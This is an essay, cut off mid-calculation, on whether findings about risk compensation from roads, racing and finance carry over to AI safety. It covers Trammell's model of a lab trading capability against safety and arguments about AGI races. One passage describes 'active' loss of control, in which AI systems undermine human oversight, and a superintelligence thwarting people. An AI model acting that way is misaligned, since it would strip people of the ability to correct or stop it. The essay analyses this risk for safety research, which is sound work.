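# Risk compensation when the catastrophe happens only once: how far road and market findings apply to AI

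## Risk compensation and the question of whether it carries over to AI

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. Researchers have studied it mostly on roads, where a driver with a seat belt or better brakes may go faster or pay less attention, and so lose some of the added safety. In *Risky business* (2000), a survey of the subject for specialists in injury prevention, James Hedlund describes people who "use up" the additional safety through riskier actions. The idea has since been applied to finance, sport and medicine. More recently, some writers have applied it to AI, worrying that progress in AI safety will encourage companies and governments to build more dangerous systems.

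A country with millions of drivers can use its yearly crash counts to find out whether people are taking too many risks. A catastrophe with advanced AI might happen only once and leave nobody able to adjust, so it is unclear how much of the road research applies.

In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* (2023), the economist David Henderson illustrates the basic mechanism with a story. He was driving at 65 to 70 miles per hour when his daughter, aged about seven, asked to unbuckle so that she could reach a book in the back of the car. He and his wife agreed, and he slowed to 55 and watched the road more carefully. Risk compensation is the reverse adjustment, in which the driver speeds up once the belt is fastened again. Speeding up in this way is not a mistake. Henderson argues that the faster trip is itself a benefit, and that a driver who has been made safer will give up some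 of that safety to save time.

The *offset* is the share of a safety gain that people lose through riskier behaviour. Suppose new brakes would save 100 lives a year if everyone drove as before. If they save only 70, there is a partial offset of 30 percent. If they save none, the offset is complete, and if deaths go up, it is more than complete.

The most famous estimate is that riskier driving offset nearly all the benefit of car safety rules. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the rules that had made American carmakers fit seat belts, padded instrument panels and other safety features from the 1960s on. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. Peltzman found no overall reduction in deaths; fewer car occupants died, but more pedestrians did. Later work mostly finds partial offsets. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting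 behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the engineering gains were much larger. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says his critics accept the offsetting response but argue about its size.

### Wilde's feedback loop

None of this yet explains how drivers find out how much risk they are running. The Canadian psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed an answer, which he called risk homeostasis. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) sets it out as a loop:

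1. Drivers have a target level of risk, which is the amount they will accept in exchange for what driving gives them. It depends on the costs and benefits they expect from safe and risky behaviour.
2. At any moment they also perceive some level of risk in the road, the car and their own skill.
3. When perceived risk falls below the target, they drive more boldly. When it rises above the target, they take more care.
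4. Everyone's adjustments together, over a year say, produce a certain number of accidents of a certain severity.
5. After a delay, that accident rate changes the level of risk perceived by "the survivors", and the process goes back to step 2.

Wilde compares this to a thermostat. The target is the temperature on the dial, and the accident rate is the temperature of the room. Opening a window cools the room for a while, but only turning the dial changes its temperature permanently.

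A new safety device enters at step 2. Drivers guess how much safer it makes them and adjust their driving to match. If they guess wrong, accidents rise or fall until step 5 corrects the guess. Wilde's example is the switch from left-hand to right-hand traffic in Sweden and Iceland. Serious accidents dropped sharply at first because people thought the roads had become very dangerous. Then drivers discovered they had overestimated the danger, and the accident rate returned to its earlier trend.

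Few road researchers accept all of risk homeostasis theory, particularly its claim that accidents always return to the target level, but risk compensation doesn't depend on the theory. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a 2023 study of behaviour during the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes the two. Compensation is a pattern of behaviour in which one action lowers the chance of harm and prompts another that raises it. Homeostasis is a proposed psychological explanation for that pattern, in which people try to keep perceived risk at a preferred level. The theory's feedback loop is still useful to someone who rejects that explanation, because it shows where information has to come in.

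Step 5 depends on survivors. A driver who dies in a crash learns nothing from it, but other drivers can correct their sense of the danger. If one accident ended driving for everybody, steps 1 to 4 would still run as before: people would have a level of risk they accept, form an impression of the danger, and speed up when they felt safer. Only step 5 would be missing. Wilde allows that a thermometer with a constant error will hold a room at the wrong temperature indefinitely. Similarly, a wrong guess about a safety device would stay wrong unless something other than accidents corrected it.

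Step 5 carries *outcome feedback*, meaning information from the feared event itself, such as crashes, deaths or losses. Drivers also get *indirect feedback* from things that fall short of the event, such as near misses, tests, small failures and the feel of the controls. In New South Wales, for instance, drivers went 3.2 km/h faster for every extra 30 centimetres of lane width, and they are very unlikely to have learned this from accident statistics. A *one-shot catastrophe*, an event so severe and irreversible that those responsible get no second attempt, removes useful outcome feedback but leaves any indirect feedback in place.

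### Rare, irreversible, global, and without feedback

"AI is not like driving" can mean at least four things: the feared event may be rare, it may be irreversible, it may be global, or people may get no outcome feedback about it. Arguments about AI often combine these properties, but in other cases one can easily occur without the others.

A fatal crash is irreversible for the person who dies, but it is local, and such crashes are common enough in a large country to give the transport ministry plenty of feedback. Individual drivers lack that feedback because a fatal crash is rare for any one of them. *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage* (2021) describes young drivers who take risks, meet no crash or penalty, and may wrongly learn that their driving is acceptable.

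The COVID-19 pandemic was rare and global, but most societies recovered from it, and governments counted the deaths daily. Passing the virus to a stranger was common, and the stranger usually got better, yet the person responsible would seldom have heard about it. Outcome feedback can therefore be missing even when the harm is frequent and mostly reversible. The mask study found that people did move closer when a mask was worn, though the compensation was at best partial. This is some reason to think that people can compensate without ever seeing the outcomes, but a government's decisions about AI are a very different case.

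Definitions of the worst cases tend to specify two of the four properties, irreversibility and global scope. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), for example, defines an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. This definition leaves open how probable the event is. Calling such an event "rare" can mislead, because the fact that something has never happened doesn't show that its probability is low.

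The AI catastrophe that matters most for risk compensation is *loss of control*, a lasting inability of people to correct or stop advanced AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. It notes that many discussions concern "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. People might survive this and understand what had gone wrong, but they would have no way to use that outcome feedback. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), people could stop a superintelligence determined to thwart them only before it reached that level. If so, they would have to learn everything useful from indirect feedback. It is disputed whether AI allows only one try, and people could first survive and study smaller failures.

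### What a reported safety advance could change

Suppose a laboratory announces a method that makes its models much more reliable, and the method works. What do the laboratory and its rivals do next?

Philip Trammell, in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024), suggests that risk compensation may already have happened in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes AI more reliable, all else equal. It may also have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models than they would have otherwise. He offers this as an arguable example and says he doesn't know whether the effect is large or small for AI.

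*Safeguarding the Safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes two ways alignment work, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, could backfire like this. The first is a false sense of security, where the work persuades people that the risks are low and they skip precautions they would otherwise have taken. The second is the "dangerous valley", where a system becomes safe enough for its developer to want to go ahead but is still too dangerous for everyone else, who would bear much of the harm from a failure. The false sense of security depends on people misjudging the risk, whereas a developer in the valley may know the risk precisely and find it worth taking.

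A safety advance could weaken one of the reasons states have for holding back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence threatens the racing states themselves, through war between great powers, loss of control, and the concentration of power at home. They argue that informed and rational states would prefer mutual restraint, and would race only if they believed that others would. If one government became convinced that its engineers had solved control, it would worry less about losing control. The other two dangers would remain, so restraint need not collapse, but the government's rivals may well expect it to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related point about deterrence, the idea that states could slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. For deterrence to work without escalation, the main parties must already share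 certain basic beliefs. An announcement that convinces only one side could cause those beliefs to diverge.

These are arguments about what could happen, without measurements of an offset. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) doesn't measure one either. It applies the seat-belt argument directly to AI, citing the sociologist Bruno Latour to warn that safety features can lead operators to behave more riskily. The warning is fair, but as evidence about AI developers it adds little to the road studies, which mostly find that seat belts still save lives.

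Competition alone can also lead companies and countries to accept larger risks, as the *International AI Safety Report* points out. A company that publishes safety research in March and releases a riskier model in June may be compensating, but it may equally be chasing a competitor and would have released the model anyway. Only the extra risk caused by the gain in safety counts as risk compensation.

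### Three questions in one

"Does risk compensation carry over to AI?" is really three questions, and the answers could differ.

Safety measures against a one-shot catastrophe can make people less cautious only if fear of it was holding them back. Trammell expects strong compensation where fear of an accident makes people do far less than they otherwise would, and weak compensation where it doesn't. One reader replied to his essay that AI developers were showing no such restraint, and that the world might well go on at full speed until it met "death or glory". In that case, no loss of caution would offset the benefit of safety work. Trammell largely agreed about 2024, but thought that restraint, and compensation with it, had a good chance of growing as systems became more powerful.

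The size of the offset depends on how much people stand to gain by taking more risk, which formal models can make precise, so a percentage from road studies can't simply be applied to AI. The size matters a great deal because a partial offset still leaves people safer than before, even when a catastrophe can happen only once. The calculation also has to include how bad a failure would be. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) gives the example of a climber whose chalk lets her get higher before she falls. If she was going to fall anyway, the chalk has made the fall worse. The argument is valid on its assumptions, but it makes the strong assumptions that safety measures postpone the first failure until the system is more powerful and that a failure then does more damage. Someone who thinks good safety work could prevent the failure altogether has no reason to give up safety measures.

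The one-shot case differs most from the road in whether anyone can correct the mistake afterwards. If developers overrate a safety method and relax too far, they will have no annual count of catastrophes from which to learn of their error. Better information of any kind would also do little about the dangerous valley, where the developer has made no mistake. Only indirect feedback might still correct honest mistakes, and Sweden's switch to driving on the right shows how hard it is to judge what such feedback can do alone. Wilde credits the accident rate with bringing Swedish drivers back to their old habits. But those drivers were also on the road every day, getting used to the right-hand side and noticing how seldom anything nearly went wrong. Because they had both kinds of feedback at once, we can't tell from the accident figures which kind changed their behaviour.

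## Road and market studies: what feedback people had

A country gets quick and frequent feedback about fatal risk on its roads, but an individual driver gets almost none. People who doubt that road research applies to AI often assume that drivers themselves get such feedback.

The US road safety agency estimates that 1.10 people died in 2025 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The average licensed driver covered 13,735 miles in 2024, a figure that comes from the Federal Highway Administration, in FHWA's *Our Nation’s Highways 2026* (2026). So:

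100,000,000 miles ÷ 1.10 deaths ≈ 90.9 million miles per death

90.9 million miles ÷ 13,735 miles a year ≈ 6,600 years of driving per death

An average driver would have to drive for roughly 6,000 to 7,000 years to expect one death. Because a fatal crash often involves two or more drivers, a driver would be in one somewhat more often than this. Drunk drivers and teenagers also face a higher risk, but for the average driver the interval is still thousands of years. The death rate was lower still at the start of 2026, at 0.99 per 100 million miles (NHTSA, *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats*, 2026), though first-quarter rates are usually below the rate for the whole year.

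Meanwhile about 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, roughly 100 a day.

In Wilde's feedback loop, drivers learn from everybody's accidents and not only their own. Jackson (1991), in *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory*, gives the formula behind it:

A = R × H × N

In Wilde's theory, a population's total accident loss depends on its average target level of risk, the average number of hours people spend on the road and the number of people. A safety device doesn't change the target level of risk, so according to the theory it reduces accident loss only until drivers find out that the loss has dropped.

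Wilde's critics in injury research asked whether motorists were supposed to study the accident tables every year. A thermostat sends a signal to the furnace, but the critics could see nothing similar linking the national accident rate to the individual driver. Wilde pointed to the mass media, which seems a weak answer. American road deaths fell by 6.7 percent in 2025, which would be the fifth-largest fall since the current records began in 1975, and it seems unlikely that many drivers noticed, let alone sped up because of it.

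Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that after Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967, insurance claims dropped by 40 percent and were back to normal after six weeks, while deaths took two years to return. Yearly statistics could not have reached drivers within six weeks, which also suggests that drivers went by something else, though newspapers could have carried earlier counts.

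### What drivers can feel

Gibson and Crooks described how this could work with brakes as early as 1938, in a footnote that Jackson quotes. They proposed that a driver sees how far ahead the car can safely go, senses how far it needs to stop, and keeps the ratio between the two distances constant. Suppose someone likes to have 60 metres of clear road when the car needs 30 to stop, and new brakes cut the stopping distance to 20. After a little practice, and without having to crash, the driver feels comfortable with 40 metres, which keeps the ratio at two to one. Gibson and Crooks made an exception for emergencies, so they still expected better brakes to prevent some accidents.

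Later researchers saw something similar with anti-lock brakes. Drivers who had them tended to follow the car in front more closely, as Henderson mentions at Econlib.

Wilde's critics argued that drivers may well speed up when they get better brakes or headlights, because they notice the difference on every trip. Drivers should hardly react to an airbag, a tougher windscreen or a signpost that snaps off on impact, because these do nothing until the crash and many drivers don't know about them. Leonard Evans, a traffic researcher at General Motors, made much the same distinction in the 1980s. He expected drivers to respond to changes they could perceive, and saw no measurable response to those they couldn't. Even where drivers do react, the critics saw no reason why millions of different adjustments should add up to exactly the old death rate.

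Seat belts are a useful test because the wearer knows about the belt, but it doesn't affect the steering. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied belt laws using data on belt use from every US jurisdiction (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2008, *Seat Belt Usage and Compensating Behavior*). They found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers compensate.

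Wilde replied by citing a study which found that people drove cars with airbags more aggressively, apparently by enough to cancel the benefit to the driver. If that is right, drivers can compensate for a safety feature they have only read about. His critics answered that several other studies showed clear falls in driver deaths in cars with airbags. Those falls are good evidence against a complete offset, but they don't rule out a partial one, because people could drive somewhat more aggressively and still be much safer overall.

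Wilde also argued that between 1927 and 1987 deaths per kilometre fell by a factor of about nine while deaths per head showed no clear trend, as though people had offset the whole improvement by travelling more. The critics replied that American deaths per head fell by 26 percent between 1966 and 1987, and by another 18 percent in the following years. For Wilde to be right, drivers who could not see the national figures must also have kept lowering the risk per kilometre at just the rate at which they drove more kilometres, which would be a strange coincidence.

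In a simulator, researchers can watch people adjust from the first minute. Hoyes, Stanton and Taylor, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, had 70 people drive under two conditions. The cars ahead moved at 20 to 30 mph in one condition and 30 to 40 mph in the other. The faster traffic left less time to overtake before an oncoming car arrived. In this more dangerous condition, people made fewer risky overtakes and hit fewer other cars, so within ten minutes they had more than made up for the added danger. But they also drove faster and closer to the car in front, both of which are riskier. A simpler explanation for the drop in overtaking is that people have less reason to overtake a faster car, but Hoyes and colleagues discuss and reject it.

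Hoyes and colleagues couldn't say whether their drivers reacted on sight to the tighter gaps or learned from collisions and near misses. Jackson's own experiment has the same limitation. He had 24 people drive four ten-minute sessions each, under a high or a low speed limit, and charged them either fifty cents or two dollars for an accident. They crashed more when an accident cost fifty cents, and about equally often under either limit. With only 24 people, though, this is weak evidence that the limit made no difference. Both experiments let people crash repeatedly without injury, an opportunity most drivers never have.

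### Racing drivers, who crash often

Racing comes closest to the popular picture of drivers who learn from frequent accidents. NASCAR, the main American organisation for stock car racing, had about 3,000 crashes in five years without a death in competition, according to ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* (2006). Racing drivers learn how well the equipment works from their own crashes and from those of other drivers.

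Economists have also looked for offsetting behaviour in racing. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, argued that evidence of it had been hard to find mainly because ordinary accident data combine so many factors. Fewer of these factors vary in NASCAR, where the cars are alike, the rules prescribe the safety equipment, the drivers are all very good and the organisers postpone races when it rains. Sobel and Nesbit used races from 1972 to 1993. Acharya (2015), in *Does society's suppression of risk actually increase risk-taking behaviour?*, lists their data as covering injuries, accidents, cautions (periods when officials slow the race, usually after an incident), speed, distance, the number of cars and prize money.

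They found that a 10 percent improvement in safety led to about 2 percent more reckless driving, which wasn't enough to raise the number of injuries. Building Speed explains that they then repeated the test on five long-serving drivers, including Richard Petty, to make sure that people who ran only a few races hadn't produced the result. Those five also had more accidents as their cars got safer.

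Suppose "10 percent safer" means that a crash is 10 percent less likely to injure the driver, and that crashes rise in proportion to recklessness. Injuries are then 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of what they were. This is a fall of 8.2 percent instead of 10, so the drivers' response offsets 18 percent of the gain. Andrew Maness later studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013. *Safer cars and offsetting behaviour* (2014) reports that recklessness rose by up to 3.8 percent for the same improvement, which by the same arithmetic is an offset of up to about a third. Drivers clearly responded to safer cars, but their response cancelled much less than the full benefit.

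Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied one large change, a rule requiring drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Ross (2009), in *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR*, notes that Sobel and Nesbit's data did not include this rule. After it took effect, accidents per race increased but serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, so the extra accidents offset very little of the drivers' gain in safety. Spectators and pit crews, whom the restraint did not protect, faced more danger.

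The large offset comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects* found that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 had an average effect of zero on the number of driver casualties.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* (2011) also shows that drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them.

That doesn't fit well with the argument about visible features. A neck restraint doesn't improve a car's grip, and under that argument drivers should ignore equipment that matters only in a crash. But racing drivers see so many crashes that they learn what the equipment does, and they make their living by using whatever safety margin they have. Perhaps drivers' responses depend on whether they find out about a safety gain at all, and ordinary drivers mostly find out through the pedals and the steering wheel.

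Some of the extra crashes may not have been caused by bolder driving. From 1988 NASCAR required restrictor plates, which reduce engine power, at its faster events. O'Roark and Wood (2004) found that more cars crashed in these races, but found no systematic evidence of more injuries. Cars with similar, limited power tend to run in a tight pack, where one mistake can wreck a dozen.

Racing may also show what happens when the deaths stop. Dale Earnhardt, NASCAR's biggest star, died at Daytona in 2001. By 2015, Building Speed counted only eight full-time drivers in the top series who had raced when drivers were still dying, and about four who had been on the track the day Earnhardt died. The worry is that drivers who have never lost a colleague will take crashing lightly, but no crash figures for the newer drivers are given to support it.

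### Markets: daily prices and rare crises

Investors get far more feedback than drivers. Prices move every second, and a trader knows by the evening whether the day's risks made money. But nearly all of this feedback concerns ordinary gains and losses. Banks, for example, use a measure called value-at-risk, often set at the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in a hundred. In a year of about 250 trading days, a bank should see two or three worse days, so it can soon tell if the estimate is badly off. It can learn very little from those days about how much it would lose in the worst week in fifty years.

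A reader of Henderson's article at Econlib compared the Peltzman effect to the economist Hyman Minsky's theory that financial stability breeds instability. Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring developed a psychological version of this idea in the 1980s, after banks had lent heavily to developing countries that then could not repay. They called it disaster myopia, the tendency to increasingly underestimate the probability of a rare shock as time passes without one.

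People judge how likely a crisis is partly by how easily they can recall one, so their estimate falls as time passes without one. Once it falls below some threshold, they treat it as zero and stop planning for a crisis. Laboratory subjects who learn from experience also tend to give rare events too little weight. Competition makes the problem worse, because a bank that still charges borrowers for the risk of a crisis loses business to banks that have forgotten the risk, and it may be twenty years before a crisis justifies the charge.

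Disaster myopia counts as risk compensation when bankers lend more because a quiet decade has made them feel safer. But a quiet decade isn't a safety measure. If nothing has become safer, the extra lending adds risk with no safety gain to offset it.

There is some evidence that caution fades like this. Allen Berger and Gregory Udell found that American banks between 1980 and 2000 lent more freely the more time had passed since their last spell of bad loans, which fits the idea that loan officers forget, or never learn, what a bad loan looks like. An improving economy could also explain part of the pattern. Households seem to remember for longer. Using American surveys from 1960 to 2007, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel found that people who had lived through poor stock returns took less financial risk. Recent returns mattered most, but those from decades earlier still had some effect.

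The most telling case is from Amsterdam in 1772, when a syndicate that had borrowed to speculate in shares went bankrupt. Its lenders eventually got all their money back, so for them it was a near miss. Peter Koudijs and Hans-Joachim Voth found that these lenders still demanded much more collateral on later loans, while lenders with no stake in the syndicate carried on largely as before, even though the episode was public knowledge.

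### Feedback for the driver and feedback for the researcher

Individual drivers learn little from national accident figures, but Koornstra, in *A general system approach to collective and individual risk in road safety*, argues that society as a whole does learn, and that death rates have fallen because it builds better roads, replaces old cars and changes the rules. He rejects the view that the fall comes from individual drivers gaining experience, because drivers have far more practice with minor accidents than with fatal ones, yet the death rate has fallen faster than the injury rate. Death rates also track time more closely than total distance driven, as one would expect if the improvement came from slow work such as building motorways.

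Researchers depend on the counts too, often for people who never looked at them:

| Finding | What the people taking the risk had to go on | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers with anti-lock brakes follow more closely | The feel of the brakes | Distances between cars |
| Belt laws save lives, with no clear compensation | Knowing that they were wearing a belt | Deaths and belt use across the US |
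| Simulator drivers adjust within ten minutes | Visible gaps, collisions and near misses | Overtakes and collisions |
| Racing drivers crash more in safer cars | Frequent crashes, their own and other people's | Accidents and injuries over many races |
| Amsterdam lenders demand more collateral | A narrow escape with their own money | The terms of later loans |

The people in the middle column went by what they could feel or what happened to them or nearby, without needing a national total. In racing and the simulators, this included many survivable crashes.

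The right-hand column also matters because distances between cars and the terms of loans can show that people are taking more or less risk, but not what share of a safety gain has been lost. Calculating that share requires knowing how many deaths or injuries a device should have prevented and how many it did prevent. An outsider could detect compensation without any catastrophe by checking whether AI companies cut their testing after a safety advance. Estimating the percentage offset would require either a count of catastrophes or a model to use in place of that count.

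## Economic models of risk-taking when one failure ends everything

Economists have no AI catastrophes to count, but they can make assumptions about an AI lab's goals and beliefs and work out how it would respond to better safety.

### A lab with one decision to make

Trammell's 2024 essay does this with one lab and one decision. People outside the lab do some amount of safety work, S. The lab sees this and chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is and how widely it deploys it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe straight away or turns out to be safe. The chance that everyone survives is

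e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. At C = 0 survival is certain. More capability lowers the chance, more safety work raises it, and doubling both leaves it where it was.

If the catastrophe happens, the lab's payoff is 0. Otherwise it is C + k. Trammell measures capability by how much the lab values it, so each extra unit of C adds one unit of payoff. The constant k is the value the lab puts on life without any dangerous AI, compared with the catastrophe. The lab therefore picks C to make this as large as possible:

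expected payoff = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

Raising C slightly increases the payoff after survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k). It also cuts the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab keeps going until the two rates are equal:

1/(C + k) = 1/S, so C = S − k

Putting this choice back into the survival formula gives

survival = e^(−(S − k)/S) = e^(−(1 − k/S))

C can't go below zero, so when S is no larger than k the lab builds nothing dangerous. The table uses k = 1, and its last two columns also cap capability at 3.

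| Safety work S | C the lab chooses | Survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Without the ceiling, every increase in safety work makes survival less likely. If S rose from 2 to 4 and the lab stayed at C = 1, survival would rise from 61 to 78 percent, a gain of 17 points. Instead, the lab moves up to C = 3 and survival falls to 47 percent, 31 points below that 78 percent. This is an offset of nearly 180 percent, well beyond the complete offset in the Formula One study.

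At S = 4, the lab does better by moving to C = 3, which is worth 0.47 × 4 = 1.89 to it, than by staying at C = 1, which would be worth 0.78 × 2 = 1.56. Trammell compares the lab to a shopper. When carrots get cheaper, some shoppers buy so many more that they go home with fewer potatoes. Similarly, safety work reduces the chance of survival the lab gives up for each unit of capability, and the lab can respond by adding so much capability that it ends up less likely to survive.

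The effect of safety work depends on k. At k = 0, the lab thinks life without AI is as bad as the catastrophe, and its extra risk-taking completely offsets any safety work, so survival stays at 37 percent. At a negative k, the lab thinks life without AI is even worse than the catastrophe, and safety work helps. At k = −1, for example, survival rises from 22 percent at S = 2 to 33 percent at S = 10. Safety work lowers survival when k is positive, which Trammell considers the most plausible case. A lab with a positive k cares more about staying alive, so it starts out very cautious and has a lot of caution to give up as safety work increases.

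For example, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

### What the ceiling does

Later safety work made each flight much less likely to crash. Passengers didn't respond by demanding reckless flying, because even a plane flown with no thought for safety would save them only a few minutes and some money.

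The ceiling represents this limit, the most capability the lab could use or afford if safety were no concern. In the table, the lab reaches the ceiling at S = 4. After that, more safety work can't lead it to add capability, so survival rises from 47 percent to 74 percent at S = 10. Overall, survival first falls and then recovers. Trammell doubts that real compensation would stop so abruptly and expects that a little would always remain.

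He uses heroin as an example of being far below the ceiling. Danger is presumably the main reason far fewer people use heroin than alcohol. He thinks that if heroin became as safe as alcohol, it would eventually be more popular than alcohol is now and kill more people than heroin does today.

These are extreme results from a very simple model, and Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most real cases. One reason is that safety work done after the lab has settled on C improves the chance of survival until the lab builds something bigger.

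In the model, the lab forms a belief about the danger by looking at the safety work, then adjusts how much risk it takes. It does this even though nobody has ever seen a catastrophe, so the lack of past AI catastrophes is no reason to expect that developers won't compensate.

### When the lab overrates its safety work

Now suppose the lab believes that S is twice its true value. If S is really 2, the lab thinks it is 4 and chooses C = 3. It expects a 47 percent chance of survival, but the true chance is e^(−3/2), or 22 percent. A well-informed lab would have chosen C = 1 and had a 61 percent chance.

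Accident counts can't correct this mistake. Survival wouldn't reveal it, because the lab already thought survival was quite likely, and after a catastrophe nobody would be left to revise the estimate. Working out what people can learn from a run of safe releases is harder.

The opposite mistake can last just as long. A lab that believes S is 1 when it is really 2 will build nothing dangerous, so it misses some of the possible payoff and never learns that its belief was wrong.

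A constant exaggeration lowers the chance of survival at every level of S, but it doesn't change the direction of the effect. Trammell points out that exaggerating each *improvement* matters more. Suppose the lab believes S is the square of its true value. When S rises from 2 to 4, the lab thinks it has risen from 4 to 16 and raises C from 3 to 15. The chance of survival falls from 22 percent to about 2 percent. A lab that overestimates the gain from each new alignment result is therefore in more danger than one that is steadily overconfident.

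Only indirect feedback could correct these beliefs. Trammell suggests using model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, to warn a developer that the risk is higher than it thinks. One reader of his essay proposed publicising how little a safety project has achieved whenever people overrate it. This could help, though a lab may not want to listen.

### Whether developers are holding back

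One reader of the essay objected that developers in 2024 were showing little restraint. If that is right, they were already close to the ceiling in the model, and a lab at the ceiling doesn't compensate at all.

This is not reassuring, because a lab can be at the ceiling either because its systems are safe or because it badly overrates their safety. Suppose the true S is 1 but the lab believes it is 5. The lab goes to the ceiling of 3, and its chance of survival is 5 percent. Doubling the true S raises that chance to 22 percent, with no compensation. Safety work is extremely valuable in this case, but only because the lab is taking far too much risk.

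Trammell expects more restraint later because the stakes will be higher. Once a developer can build something that would bring utopia if it worked and disaster if it didn't, it will be afraid enough to choose a C further below the ceiling, and more safety work will then tempt it to raise C.

The reader who raised the objection made another point, which I think deserves more attention than it got.

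When every developer is holding back, the one most likely to press ahead is the one that believes the risk is lowest. Research that gives everyone a similar picture of the danger makes an unusually low estimate less likely, and a good deal of technical safety work does this as a by-product. Trammell readily agreed. Safety work that mostly informs people is much less likely to backfire than work that mostly makes bigger systems seem like an acceptable risk.

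### The doomed climber

A safety measure might also make things worse without anyone choosing to take more risk. The climber whose chalk helps her to a higher fall comes from the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), who turn the example into a general argument in *AI Safety*. It has four premises:

1. An AI safety failure will happen. By failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
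2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. They let the system run for longer before it fails, and it grows in the meantime. This isn't quite risk compensation, because nobody has to react to feeling safer. The argument also doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions, such as sterilising a scalpel, because they don't make the thing being used more powerful.

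Safety measures make failure less likely, but a modest reduction isn't enough if the later failure would be much deadlier. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill 10 million. If safety measures cut the chance of the later failure from certainty to one half, expected deaths are still 5 million. That chance would have to fall below one in a thousand for expected deaths to be lower than if the early failure were certain.

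Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so fast, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the innermost tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. A powerful system doesn't need such precision to do damage. And even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, safety will sometimes lag behind.

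These are reasons to worry, but whether failure is eventually certain depends on the *hazard*, the probability that each release causes the catastrophe given that none has yet. With a constant hazard of 3 percent, the chance of getting through 100 releases is about 5 percent, and the chance of failure approaches 100 percent as releases continue. If the hazard starts at 3 percent and halves with every release, the chance of never failing is about 94 percent. We can't learn from dartboards which of these cases is closer to the truth for AI.

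One reader of an online post by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne objected that they had overlooked a pause in AI development, the main safety measure that some campaigners want. A pause doesn't help AI become more powerful before it fails, so the third premise doesn't apply to it.

The argument is weakest on what happens after a small failure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much bigger, but you should obviously save it anyway. They accept this, but reply that an early AI disaster might prevent a later one, just as the loss of the village might put the town on its guard.

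The case against safety measures depends on people learning from the early disaster, or at least being frightened into stopping. If they ignore it, withholding safety measures has only added to the harm, much as withholding chalk from a climber might only add a broken ankle. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. But a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, while the AI industry would still have its chips, models and research after an accident and would resume from about where it left off.

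They make one large concession, that some safety measures may reduce expected harm even when they encourage more risk-taking. Handles fixed to the cliff would help the climber get higher, but she could also grab one as she fell, so the expected injury might be smaller even from a greater height. A reliable way to shut down a misbehaving system is more like a handle than like chalk, because it can limit the harm after something goes wrong. Trammell similarly would prefer, other things equal, work that makes the medium-capability system already on its way to release safer, without also making it safer to deploy the powerful system that developers were afraid to release.

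### Rivals who would all die together

Unlike Trammell's lab, a firm with competitors can't avoid the catastrophe by building nothing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and the share that goes to speed rises with the number of firms. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

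In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, Wioletta Dziuda explains why a firm might compete in a market despite the risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe would hit the firm "whether they're in the market or not", so it may as well take part and hope to win.

As a hypothetical example, suppose winning is worth 10 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −50, and the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if a rival builds AGI.

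Stay out: 0.3 × (−50) = −15

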